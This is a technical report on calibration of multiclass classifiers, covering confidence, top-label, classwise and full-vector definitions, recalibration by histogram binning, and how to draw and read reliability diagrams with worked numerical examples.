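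Two sets of forecasts can have the same Brier score but different kinds of error. Hoessly drew true risks uniformly between 0 and 1 and altered the perfect forecasts in two ways: by adding 0.1 to all of them, or by adding 0.1 to a random half and subtracting it from the rest. The perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.166 on the halved scale, and both altered versions had 0.176. In the first version, a forecast of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 0.4, and the extra 0.01 is miscalibration. In the second, a forecast of 0.5 covers equal numbers of cases with true risks of 0.4 and 0.6. Those risks average 0.5, so the forecasts are calibrated except near 0 and 1, and the extra 0.01 is almost entirely grouping loss. Subtracting 0.1 from every forecast would remove nearly all the added error in the first version but increase the error in the second.

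## What it means for the top prediction to be calibrated

Suppose the home-repair website's classifier gives a message the vector (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), so plumbing is the top prediction and the confidence is 0.4. To test the 0.4 we need a group of comparable messages, and there are at least four we could use:

- all messages with a confidence of 0.4, whatever the top prediction;
- messages with a confidence of 0.4 and plumbing as the top prediction;
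- messages where plumbing has a probability of 0.4, even if another class has more;
- messages with exactly the same vector.

Each way of grouping gives a definition of calibration. Write $y$ for the true class, $\hat c$ for the top prediction and $\hat p$ for the confidence. In the same order as the groups, the definitions are:

| Definition | Condition | Must hold for |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | $P(y=\hat c \mid \hat p=p)=p$ | every confidence $p$ |
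| Top-label calibration | $P(y=c \mid \hat c=c,\ \hat p=p)=p$ | every class $c$ and confidence $p$ |
| Classwise calibration | $P(y=c \mid f_c=p)=p$ | every class $c$ and probability $p$ |
| Full-vector calibration | $P(y=c \mid f=v)=v_c$ | every class $c$ and vector $v$ |

The names for these kinds of calibration vary a lot between papers. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, use "top-label" for what this report calls confidence calibration, and Lane treats the two names as synonyms. A low "top-label calibration error" in Kumar and colleagues' sense is no evidence that the classes are calibrated separately. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call top-label calibration "class-wise confidence calibration". They use "marginal calibration" for the weak requirement that each class's average probability equals its overall frequency,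 while Kumar and colleagues' "marginal calibration error" measures classwise calibration. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) uses "strong calibration" for full-vector calibration. Checking what is to the right of the bar in the formula is safer than relying on the name.

### Which definitions imply which

Full-vector calibration implies the other three. Inputs with the same vector also have the same top prediction, the same confidence and the same probability for each class, so each group in the other definitions is a union of full-vector groups. If plumbing occurs 40% of the time in each of these smaller groups, it also occurs 40% of the time in the combined group. Top-label calibration implies confidence calibration for the same reason. Resin and colleagues show with counterexamples that no other implications hold among the four.

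The forecaster that predicts the six orderings of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) passes the first three tests but fails the fourth. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) use a forecaster of this kind in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* to show that the weaker tests can all miss the same errors.

It is tempting to rank classwise calibration above confidence calibration, since it covers every class, and Valdenegro-Toro does so. But Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with 40 inputs, ten for each forecast:

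| Forecast | Inputs in classes 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

Class 1 has a probability of 0.4 in the second and third rows, and 8 of those 20 inputs (40%) belong to it. The other classes and probabilities match too, so the classifier is classwise calibrated. But the top prediction has a confidence of 0.4 in the first and third rows, and it is right on 4 inputs in the first and 3 in the third, or 35% of the time. The classwise test included the second row, where 0.4 is not the highest probability, and the extra class 1 inputs there made up for the shortage in the third.

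A classwise calibrated classifier can fail to be top-label calibrated only at confidences of 0.5 or less. A probability above 0.5 is always the highest in its vector, so the messages for which the classifier gives plumbing a probability of 0.8 are exactly those with plumbing as the top prediction at confidence 0.8. Classwise and top-label calibration therefore require the same thing above 0.5. Failures at lower confidences matter more when there are many classes, because low confidences are then common on hard inputs.

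Top-label calibration does not imply classwise calibration either. Resin and colleagues consider a classifier that always returns (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) when the classes occur 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. The first class is always the top prediction and is right 40% of the time, so the classifier is top-label calibrated, but always choosing the second class would be right 50% of the time. They therefore suggest also checking modal calibration, which requires the predicted class to be the most frequent one among inputs with that top prediction. A table of predicted against true classes is enough to check this.

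### The case for top-label calibration

Suppose a classifier's top prediction has a confidence of 0.8 on each of 200 inputs. The classifier predicts class A on 100 of them and is right 90 times. It predicts class B on the other 100 and is right 70 times. Overall, 160 of the 200 predictions, or 80%, are right, so the classifier is confidence calibrated at 0.8. But that confidence is too low when it predicts A and too high when it predicts B.

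The mistake adds 100 units to the cost. As before, a wrong prediction costs 10 units of money and a check costs 2, so accepting and checking seem equally good at a confidence of 0.8. Accepting all 200 predictions costs 400 units, and so does checking them all. Accepting the predictions of A and checking those of B would cost 100 + 200 = 300 units.

The example works even if A and B are the only classes. With two classes, classwise and full-vector calibration are equivalent, but confidence calibration is not equivalent to them, because it pools (0.8, 0.2) with (0.2, 0.8) and the errors can cancel. Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues both incorrectly write that all three are equivalent in the two-class case.

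Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue for top-label calibration with an example of this kind of cancellation. A doctor tells a patient that she most likely has disease D, with probability 0.6. If the system is only confidence calibrated, 60% of all patients given a diagnosis with probability 0.6 have the disease they were told about. The patient wants to know what fraction of the people told they have D with probability 0.6 have D. That fraction could be 20% for one disease and 100% for another. They argue that a calibration test should condition on both the class and the confidence, since a system always reports them together.

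They found a milder version of the problem in a real classifier, a ResNet-50 network tested on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. Among predictions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and accuracy was almost the same. But accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Some of this spread is probably chance, because nearly 92% of the test images had a confidence above 0.9, leaving only about 800 images for all the lower bins and all ten classes. The top bin provides better evidence. Its overall gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.01, but for one class, which made up roughly 8% of all test images, the gap was about 0.05.

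To summarize such gaps, Gupta and Ramdas define a top-label version of the expected calibration error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|P(y=\hat c \mid \hat c,\hat p)-\hat p\,\big|.$$

The ordinary ECE conditions on $\hat p$ alone. In the example with A and B, the ordinary error is 0 and the top-label error is 0.1. The top-label error is never smaller than the ordinary error, because splitting a group by predicted class can only stop errors from cancelling. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the top-label error was often two to three times as large, although random noise in smaller groups also inflates the measured error.

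### Turning one problem into several yes/no problems

Top-label calibration can be broken down into yes/no questions, such as "when the classifier predicts plumbing, is it plumbing?" Researchers already had good recalibration methods for questions with two answers. Gupta and Ramdas showed how to reuse them for any definition that tests one probability at a time. For top-label calibration, the procedure is as follows:

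1. Take labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on, and record its top prediction and confidence for each.
2. Sort the examples into one pile per predicted class.
3. In the plumbing pile, label each example 1 if the job really was plumbing and 0 if not. Do the same for the other piles.
4. Fit a separate two-class recalibration method to each pile, with the confidence as its input.
5. For a new message, keep the classifier's top prediction and pass the confidence through the correction for that class.

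The predicted classes never change, so accuracy doesn't either. For confidence calibration, we put all the examples in one pile, and the label is 1 if the top prediction was right. For classwise calibration, we make one pile per class and put every example in every pile. The plumbing pile contains the plumbing probability of every message, and the label is 1 if the job was plumbing.

Full-vector calibration does not break down like this, because it conditions on all the probabilities at once.

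Gupta and Ramdas used histogram binning for the fourth step. This method sorts a pile by confidence and divides it into bins with equal numbers of examples. It then replaces each confidence with the share of 1s in its bin. If 90% of the plumbing predictions in a bin were right, every new plumbing prediction that falls in that bin gets a confidence of 0.9.

They tested the procedure on four image networks, with 5,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. The table gives the range across the four. The largest top-label gap is the maximum over all classes and bins. The last column uses histogram binning with the piles that suit each measure.

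| Measure and dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-label error, CIFAR-10 | 0.023–0.029 | 0.022–0.027 | 0.018–0.021 |
| Largest top-label gap, CIFAR-10 | 0.275–0.771 | 0.227–0.771 | 0.071–0.107 |
| Classwise error, CIFAR-10 | 0.0044–0.0059 | 0.0042–0.0050 | 0.0027–0.0036 |
| Top-label error, CIFAR-100 | 0.103–0.127 | 0.103–0.121 | 0.129–0.145 |
| Largest top-label gap, CIFAR-100 | 0.273–0.436 | 0.231–0.300 | 0.257–0.291 |
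| Classwise error, CIFAR-100 | 0.0019–0.0024 | 0.0019–0.0023 | 0.0014–0.0016 |

On CIFAR-10, the average top-label error fell only a little. The largest gap fell sharply, but this comparison is biased in favor of histogram binning because Gupta and Ramdas measured the other methods' gaps in bins of equal width. Some of those bins can contain very few images, so a single confident mistake can produce a huge gap.

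Correcting each class separately produces probabilities that may not sum to one, so researchers usually divide them by their total. When Gupta and Ramdas did this on CIFAR-10, the classwise error rose from 0.0027–0.0036 to 0.0039–0.0053. The division undoes some of the calibration that the separate corrections achieved. Without it, though, the output is not a probability vector, which makes it awkward to compute expected costs from it.

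### Rare predictions are hard to measure

On CIFAR-100, top-label histogram binning increased the top-label error. The method divides the recalibration data among the predicted classes, so with 5,000 images and 100 classes, there were about 50 images per class. The experiment then split each class's images into 15 bins, leaving three or four in each. The network predicted one of the classes only 31 times. Classwise binning did well on the same data because it uses all 5,000 images for every class.

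Gupta and Ramdas recommend fixing the number of examples per bin rather than the number of bins. They tested this on a dataset of seven forest types, where the most common class was about 100 times as frequent as the rarest. The rarest class had 183 recalibration examples, too few for two bins of 100, so it got a single bin. This kept its error about as low as the most common class's, but gave every prediction of the rarest class the same confidence, regardless of the input.

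They expect histogram binning to be competitive if there are at least 200 recalibration examples per class and 20 per bin. For Thumbtack's 95 categories, 200 per class would mean at least 19,000 labelled requests, and more if customers rarely ask for some kinds of work.

### One question for a thousand classes

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) instead pools predictions from all classes. Its top-versus-all method considers only whether the prediction for each input is correct. Gupta and Ramdas had already described this pooled procedure for confidence calibration. The 2024 paper applies it to many recalibration methods and much larger problems.

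The benefit is easiest to see on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 25,000 recalibration images, the classwise problem for each class has 25 positive examples and 24,975 negative ones. If the classifier is 80% accurate, the top-versus-all problem has 20,000 correct predictions and 5,000 wrong ones, so it has plenty of examples of each.

For six families of ImageNet classifiers, histogram binning applied separately to each class left an average ECE of 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points, which for two of the families was worse than no correction. Top-versus-all binning, which calibrates only the probability that the top prediction is correct, left 0.4 to 0.8 points. On a version of ImageNet with 10,450 classes, one network's error fell from 12.3 points to 5.5 with classwise binning and to 0.17 with top-versus-all binning. Top-versus-all binning also keeps the predicted class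 the same, while classwise corrections can change it and often reduced accuracy in these experiments.

These are very good results for confidence calibration, but the method cannot correct the miscalibration in the example with A and B. It applies the same correction to every confidence of 0.8, so predictions of A and B get the same new confidence. A classifier can have an ECE of half a point and still have large calibration errors for individual classes.

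The paper's defence is that the alternatives are nearly impossible to measure with so many classes. A test set with 25 images per class is too small to fill 15 bins for each predicted class. The classwise error, meanwhile, mostly measures whether tiny probabilities are calibrated. On a balanced test set with 1,000 classes, an accurate classifier gives any one class a probability near zero on almost all images, so the lowest bin gets about 999 times as much weight as the highest. These problems are a good reason to report the ordinary ECE for ImageNet, but it is still uninformative about single classes.

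### Which definition a decision needs

Deciding whether to accept a prediction or send it to a person requires only the top probability if all mistakes are equally bad. With confidence calibration, a threshold computed from the losses assigned to mistakes and human review is the best rule that uses the confidence alone. Top-label calibration allows a better rule that also uses the predicted class.

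If mistakes are worse for some predicted classes than for others, even the total loss estimated from a confidence-calibrated model can be wrong. Suppose each wrong prediction of A has a loss of 10 and each wrong prediction of B has a loss of 30. If the confidence of 0.8 were accurate for each class, accepting all 200 predictions would give a total loss of 20 × 10 + 20 × 30 = 800. The actual loss is 10 × 10 + 30 × 30 = 1,000. Gupta and Ramdas describe a similar case, in which a model reports grade III cancer with 95% confidence and the patient is offered invasive treatment. Doctors need to know how many of the people given that prediction do not have grade III cancer.

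Calibration matters little when confidences are used only to rank predictions, as when the website's employees have time to check only the 50 least certain messages each day. Histogram binning can make the ranking worse because it gives many inputs the same confidence. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the chance that a correct prediction ranks above a wrong one (with ties counting half) fell from 92% to 85% after top-versus-all binning. For ranking, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* recommends methods such as temperature scaling.

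A decision about one particular class calls for classwise calibration. Kumar and colleagues imagine a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else. Whether to order a test for the aggressive cancer depends on the 10%, which is not the top probability. The website's operators would also need classwise calibration if they wanted to phone every customer whose message had at least a 2% chance of being about a gas leak.

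When some mistakes are worse than others, the best choice among several actions can depend on the whole vector of predicted probabilities, as it did for the dripping light. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compare two outputs for a self-driving car's camera. Both give a 90% chance that the road is empty, but one assigns the remaining 10% to a person and the other assigns it to an animal. The car may need to drive differently in the two cases, even though the confidence is the same.

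Even classwise and top-label calibration together are not enough here. The six-ordering forecaster passes both tests, but where it returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the true frequencies are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Suppose failing to send an electrician to an electrical fault costs 5 units and any other mismatch costs 2. Under the predicted probabilities, sending an electrician has a lower expected cost than sending a plumber (1.4 against 1.7). Under the true frequencies, sending a plumber has the lower expected cost (1.2 against 1.6).

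Full-vector calibration is very hard to check. If we round every probability to the nearest tenth and keep the sum at one, there are 66 possible vectors with three classes and 92,378 with ten. The ten-class CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, fewer than one per vector. Gupta and Ramdas consider full-vector calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes.

One way to avoid this problem is to test only the errors that affect the decision. In *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) measure calibration error relative to a utility function, which describes how good or bad each outcome is for the user. A simple check based on this idea would group the website's messages by the predicted utility of the chosen action, then compare the prediction with the average utility that followed in each group. This needs one number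 per message, however many classes there are.

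## How to draw and read a reliability diagram for the top prediction

Confidence calibration is easy to plot because it involves only the confidence for each input and whether the top prediction was right. A reliability diagram shows how often the top predictions were right at each level of confidence, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. It developed from tables of forecasts, like Hallenbeck's for rain. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) traces the modern habit of using ten bins or fewer to the ten rows in Hallenbeck's table.

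### From predictions to points

To draw the diagram, we need labelled examples that played no part in training or recalibrating the classifier.

1. Record the top prediction and its confidence for each example.
2. Mark the prediction 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. Sort the examples into bins by confidence.
4. In each bin, compute the mean confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of 1s.
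5. Plot one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.
6. Add the diagonal, an uncertainty bar for each point, and a histogram of how many examples each bin contains.

Suppose the home-repair website adds painting and roofing to its three classes, and we test the new classifier on 1,000 messages. With $C$ classes the confidence cannot be lower than $1/C$, because the probabilities would then sum to less than one. Here the floor is 0.2, so four bins of width 0.2 cover the whole range. (With Thumbtack's 95 categories, the floor is about 0.01.)

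| Confidence | Messages | Mean confidence | Top prediction right | Accuracy | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.33 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.046 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 150 | 0.51 | 69 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 250 | 0.71 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.94 | 420 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.016 |

The diagram has four points, from (0.33, 0.30) to (0.94, 0.84), and all of them are below the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, where each bin counts in proportion to its number of examples. If bin $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ examples, mean confidence $\bar p_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, then

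$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|a_k-\bar p_k|.$$

For the website, this is 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.088. Squaring the gaps before averaging gives about 0.0085, the binned reliability term for the yes/no question "was the top prediction right?". The largest gap, 0.11, is the maximum calibration error. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this error can depend on a single input if a bin contains only one.

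The classifier's mean confidence over all 1,000 messages is 0.757 and its accuracy is 0.669. The difference is 0.088, the same as the ECE. The two are always equal when every point is on the same side of the diagonal, because no gaps cancel in the overall averages. If there are points on both sides, the ECE is larger than the difference between the averages.

Guo and colleagues note that the points alone do not show how many examples each bin contains. If we keep the website's four points but reverse the counts, so that the lowest bin has 500 messages and the highest has 100, the ECE drops from 0.088 to 0.054. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a paper on why language models give inflated confidence, shades the area between the curve and the diagonal and describes the ECE as a summary of that area. The area is at best a rough guide to the ECE, because it weights every stretch of the horizontal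 axis equally, however few examples fall there.

Older diagrams placed each point at the centre of its bin. On the website's data, that would move the first point from 0.33 to 0.30, exactly onto the diagonal, and the last from 0.94 to 0.90, shrinking its gap from 0.10 to 0.06. An ECE computed from the centres would be 0.061. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a more extreme case with two bins, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. One of the four examples with a predicted probability of 0 is positive, as are three of the four with a predicted probability of 1. Each forecast is off by 0.25, but points at the bin centres, 0.25 and 0.75, would lie exactly on the diagonal. Using bin centres can also make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated by up to half the width of a bin. Plotting each point at its bin's mean confidence avoids both errors.

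Many papers draw bars instead of points. Lane prefers points joined by a line, which make the distance from the diagonal easier to see.

### How far a point can stray by chance

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will have points off the diagonal, because each accuracy comes from a limited number of examples. The usual standard error for a bin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}}.$$

The first bin's gap of 0.03 is less than one standard error, so it is not evidence of miscalibration. The second bin's gap is slightly larger than its standard error. The third bin's gap is about three and a half standard errors, and the last bin's is about six, which is too large for chance to plausibly explain. The third bin has the widest gap, but the evidence of miscalibration is stronger in the last bin because it has twice as many messages and an accuracy nearer to 1.

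Bars based on this formula go around the observed accuracy and show where the true accuracy might be. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed consistency bars, which show where the observed accuracy would probably fall if the forecasts were calibrated. They get the bars by simulation:

1. Draw as many confidences as there are test examples, at random and with replacement, from the confidences that the classifier gave.
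2. For each one, draw an outcome that is "right" with probability equal to the confidence. The simulated classifier is then calibrated by construction.
3. Sort the simulated predictions into bins and compute the accuracy in each.
4. Repeat this many times, and let each bar run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its bin's simulated accuracies.

In the website's last bin, a calibrated classifier would be right on about 470 of the 500 messages, with a standard deviation of about 5. The bar therefore runs from roughly 0.92 to 0.96, far above the observed 0.84. The third bin's bar runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.76, also above the observed 0.60. The other two points are inside their bars.

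Vaicenavicius and colleagues plot accuracy minus mean confidence, so that perfect calibration becomes a horizontal line at zero and small gaps are easier to compare. They used 1,000 simulated datasets to draw consistency bars for LeNet on CIFAR-10 and found no reason in the diagram to reject calibration. The diagrams for two newer networks, a ResNet and DenseNet, looked less compatible with calibration.

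One point slightly outside its bar is weak evidence of miscalibration. With four bins, a calibrated classifier would have at least one point outside its 90% bar about one time in three. Both kinds of bar also assume that the examples are independent. If the website's customers often send the same request twice, 500 messages contain less information than 500 separate requests, and the bars are too short.

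### What the shapes mean

Points below the diagonal show overconfidence. In the website's last bin, the predicted probabilities imply 30 mistakes among 500 messages, but there were 80.

Points above the diagonal show underconfidence. If predictions with a confidence of 0.7 are right 85% of the time, the website's employees will check messages that the classifier could have handled more cheaply.

A curve can also cross the diagonal in an S shape, starting below it at low confidence and ending above it at high confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues suggest reading such a curve horizontally, because we can change only the predicted probabilities. The lower points are too far to the right and the higher ones too far to the left, so the confidences are too close together. In a reversed S, they are too spread out. Temperature scaling cannot correct either shape, because a single temperature moves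 all confidences in the same direction. A more flexible method, such as isotonic regression, can move low and high confidences in opposite directions.

In a diagram of one class's probability, the S-shape is instead a sign of underconfidence, which is why textbooks describe it that way. Suppose there are two classes, and a classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.2 where it occurs 10% of the time and 0.8 where it occurs 90% of the time. A diagram for the first class has one point below the diagonal on the left and one above it on the right, which form an S. In the top-prediction diagram, both sets of inputs have a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9, so they form a single point above the diagonal.

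Sometimes the confidences fall into so few bins that there is hardly any curve to read. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in language models that reason before answering, omits one method from its reliability diagrams because the method's confidences all fall into one or two bins. Such clusters are common because prompted models often output only a few distinct numbers. A cluster on the diagonal means that the average confidence is about right in that narrow range. We can't tell from it what a confidence of 0.4 would mean, because the model hardly ever outputs one.

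A classifier can be a poor forecaster even if its curve follows the diagonal closely. If all the points lie between (0.64, 0.64) and (0.70, 0.70), the confidences are calibrated but differ little between easy and hard inputs. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that the reliability term measures how far the points are from the diagonal, while the resolution measures how far they are from the overall frequency of the event. In a top-prediction diagram, that frequency is the overall accuracy, so it helps to add a horizontal line at this height. For the website, the line is at 0.669 and the four points are well spread around it, with a resolution of about 0.036.

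Rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, show that similarly calibrated forecasts can differ in resolution. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, compared several forecasting methods over 92 days in 2016. Two of them were almost equally well calibrated, with reliability terms of 0.018 and 0.017. But the purely statistical forecast had a resolution of 0.056, against 0.030 for the corrected weather simulation, so it had the better Brier score, 0.206 against 0.232 on the halved scale.

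*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of when language models are calibrated, adds more of this information to its diagrams. A cross marks the overall mean confidence and accuracy, which for the website would be at (0.757, 0.669). Two overlapping histograms underneath show the confidences, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. If the histograms have nearly the same shape, the confidence helps little in finding mistakes, wherever the curve lies.

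### Where to cut the bins

Most diagrams use bins of equal width, such as 0.2 to 0.4. These are easy to read, but some may be nearly empty if most of the classifier's confidences are high. *CALIBER* drops bins with fewer than ten examples. This removes the noisiest points, but readers then need the histogram to see that the classifier sometimes gave confidences in those ranges.

The alternative is to put the same number of examples in each bin. With 250 messages per bin, the website's two lowest bins would merge into one with a mean confidence of 0.438 and an accuracy of 0.396. The 500 most confident messages would split into two bins. If the lower half had a mean confidence of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.77, and the upper half 0.99 and 0.91, the diagram would show a larger gap between confidence and accuracy in the lower half (0.12) than in the upper half (0.08). Equal-count bins show more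 detail where most of the predictions are and less elsewhere.

Wide bins can hide errors that cancel. Imagine 100 messages with a confidence of 0.62, of which 66 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.78, of which 74 are right. A bin from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a point at exactly (0.70, 0.70), but two narrower bins show a gap of 0.04 in each direction. Very narrow bins have the opposite problem, because their accuracies jump around by chance. (Chance also biases the ECE, which is a matter for the next section.)

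The choice of bins can change whether a classifier looks calibrated. Xenopoulos and colleagues plot a model that looks well calibrated with equal-count bins but miscalibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins. For one of the Niamey forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues drew diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different shapes, one with a sharp upward spike. They found that equal-count bins can also be unstable, usually because many forecasts share a value that falls on the boundary between two bins. It is therefore worth drawing a diagram with several sets of bins before trusting any detail of its shape.

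### A diagram that chooses its own bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid the choice of bins by assuming that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. Among all curves that satisfy this condition, they take the one that best fits the 1s and 0s. Statisticians call this isotonic regression, and there is a simple procedure for it, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the predictions by confidence, and treat each distinct confidence as a block with its own accuracy.
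2. Move up from the lowest confidence until a block has a lower accuracy than the block before it.
3. Merge these two blocks and compute the accuracy of the merged block.
4. If the merged block has a lower accuracy than the one before it, merge those too, and repeat until the drop is gone.
5. Continue upwards until no drops remain.
6. Plot each confidence against the accuracy of its block, and join the points with straight lines.

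Here is the result for ten predictions:

| Confidence | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) or wrong (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Height of the curve | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first drop is between 0.42 and 0.50, where a right prediction comes before a wrong one. Merging them gives an accuracy of 1/2. The prediction at 0.58 was wrong, which is another drop, so it joins the block and lowers the accuracy to 1/3. The next drop is between 0.74 and 0.81. Their merged accuracy of 1/2 is lower than the accuracy of 1 at 0.66, so that prediction joins them, and the three have an accuracy of 2/3. No drops remain.

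Each flat stretch of the curve is a bin whose boundaries come from the data, and the height of the stretch is the accuracy in that bin. In the Niamey study, a leading European system with 52 simulations gave rain probabilities in steps of 1/52. The isotonic curve had a height of 0.125 for forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 and 0.481 for forecasts from 21/52 to 42/52. It rained on less than half of the days in the second group, even though some of those forecasts were as high as 81%.

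The method has no settings, so two people with the same data will draw the same diagram. When Dimitriadis and colleagues tested it on simulated forecasts, the isotonic curve was closer to the truth than curves from equal-width or equal-count bins at every sample size, except when the true curve was almost flat and a very small number of bins did slightly better. In theory, a fixed set of bins generally leaves an error that no amount of data can remove. Equal-count bins avoid this if their number grows with the data, and at the best rate of growth their error shrinks as fast as the isotonic curve's.

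The isotonic curve's assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises is usually reasonable, but when accuracy does fall, the diagram cannot show it. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), which extends the method to other kinds of forecast, notes that such violations appear as horizontal segments. A long flat stretch can therefore mean either that the confidences in that range carry no information about accuracy or that accuracy falls as confidence rises. A binned diagram of the same data helps to distinguish the two cases.

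With few examples, it is also easy to read too much into the ends of the curve. In the table, the curve reaches an accuracy of 1 at a confidence of 0.88 because of just three correct predictions. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a 90% consistency band around the diagonal, using the same kind of simulation as Bröcker and Smith. Where the curve falls outside the band, there is evidence of miscalibration at those confidences. Their software can instead draw a confidence band around the curve, which indicates how large the miscalibration might be.

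Isotonic regression was a well-known recalibration method long before anyone used it for reliability diagrams, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes. To recalibrate, we replace each confidence with the height of the fitted isotonic curve at that confidence. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the new confidences have zero calibration error on the examples used to fit the curve. This is true however bad the original confidences were, so a diagram of recalibrated confidences needs examples that were not used to fit the curve.

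### Errors that the diagram hides

The top-prediction diagram uses one number from each probability vector, and the others can be badly wrong without moving a single point. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example with three classes and two equally common forecasts:

| Class | First forecast | True frequency | Second forecast | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
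| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both forecasts have a confidence of 0.6, and the top prediction is right 70% of the time with the first and 50% with the second. The diagram has a single point, at (0.6, 0.6), and looks perfect. But when the classifier gives the third class a probability of zero, that class occurs 20% of the time. The diagram doesn't show this error, which would be serious if the third class were gas leaks.

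Vaicenavicius and colleagues also designed a diagram for the whole probability vector. With three classes, every vector is a point in a triangle whose corners represent complete certainty. They divide the triangle into bins and draw an arrow in each, from the average forecast to the observed class frequencies. Short arrows mean good calibration. With four classes the triangle becomes a pyramid, but with five or more we can't draw the space of vectors. For CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes into three groups, which again hides any errors within a group.

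The diagram also pools the predicted classes, so their errors can cancel, as in the example with classes A and B. Readers can't recover the gap for each class from the pooled point. In a toy dataset from Silva Filho and colleagues, the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 has 11 inputs and looks overconfident by about 0.30. The seven predictions of class 1 are overconfident by 0.48, while the four predictions of class 3 are underconfident by 0.03.

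Drawing one diagram per class shows such differences. In the usual version, the horizontal axis shows the predicted probability of one class, such as plumbing, for every message, and the vertical axis shows the share of those messages that were about plumbing. This version checks classwise calibration, and its horizontal axis starts at 0 rather than $1/C$. To check top-label calibration, we would use only messages with plumbing as the top prediction and plot their confidence. Both versions are noisy for rare classes. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) draws a diagram for each class from 310 validation examples and reports the clearest improvement after recalibration for a minority class. Error bars on the points would be especially useful for that result because there are so few examples.

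The diagram also doesn't show grouping loss. If half of the 250 messages in the website's third bin came with a photograph, the classifier could be right on 72% of those and only 48% of the rest, and the point would still be at 0.60. Lane describes a grouping diagram for finding such cases. It divides the inputs in each bin into two groups, chosen to make their accuracies as different as possible, and plots both accuracies along with the overall one. This requires access to the inputs. Choosing the groups this way will also produce some difference by chance, so the accuracies should come from examples that weren't used to choose the groups.

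### The same event on both axes

A reliability diagram makes sense only if the vertical axis shows how often the event occurred whose probability is on the horizontal axis. Confidence is the predicted probability that the top prediction is right, so the vertical axis should show accuracy. If the horizontal axis instead shows the predicted probability of plumbing, the vertical axis should show the frequency of plumbing jobs.

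The top-prediction diagram is easy to confuse with the diagram for a single class. Xenopoulos and colleagues define a reliability diagram for a particular class with the average predicted probability of that class on one axis and the share of inputs whose predicted class was correct on the other. Suppose the website's classifier gives 200 messages a probability of 0.85 for electrical work and 0.1 for plumbing, and 170 turn out to be electrical jobs and 20 plumbing jobs. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated for both classes. But plotting the plumbing probability against the accuracy of the top prediction gives a point at (0.1, 0.85), which looks like extreme underconfidence. The correct points are (0.85, 0.85) in the top-prediction diagram and (0.1, 0.1) in the plumbing diagram.

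The same mistake can occur when an evaluation allows more than one answer. If a prediction counts as right whenever the true class is among the two most likely ones, the matching probability is the sum of the top two, which is 0.9 for the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Plotting top-two accuracy against only the highest probability, 0.6, would make a calibrated classifier look underconfident. An axis label such as "share of top predictions that were right" prevents most of this confusion, whereas "observed frequency" does not specify which event was counted.

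## How sample size and binning distort calibration measurements

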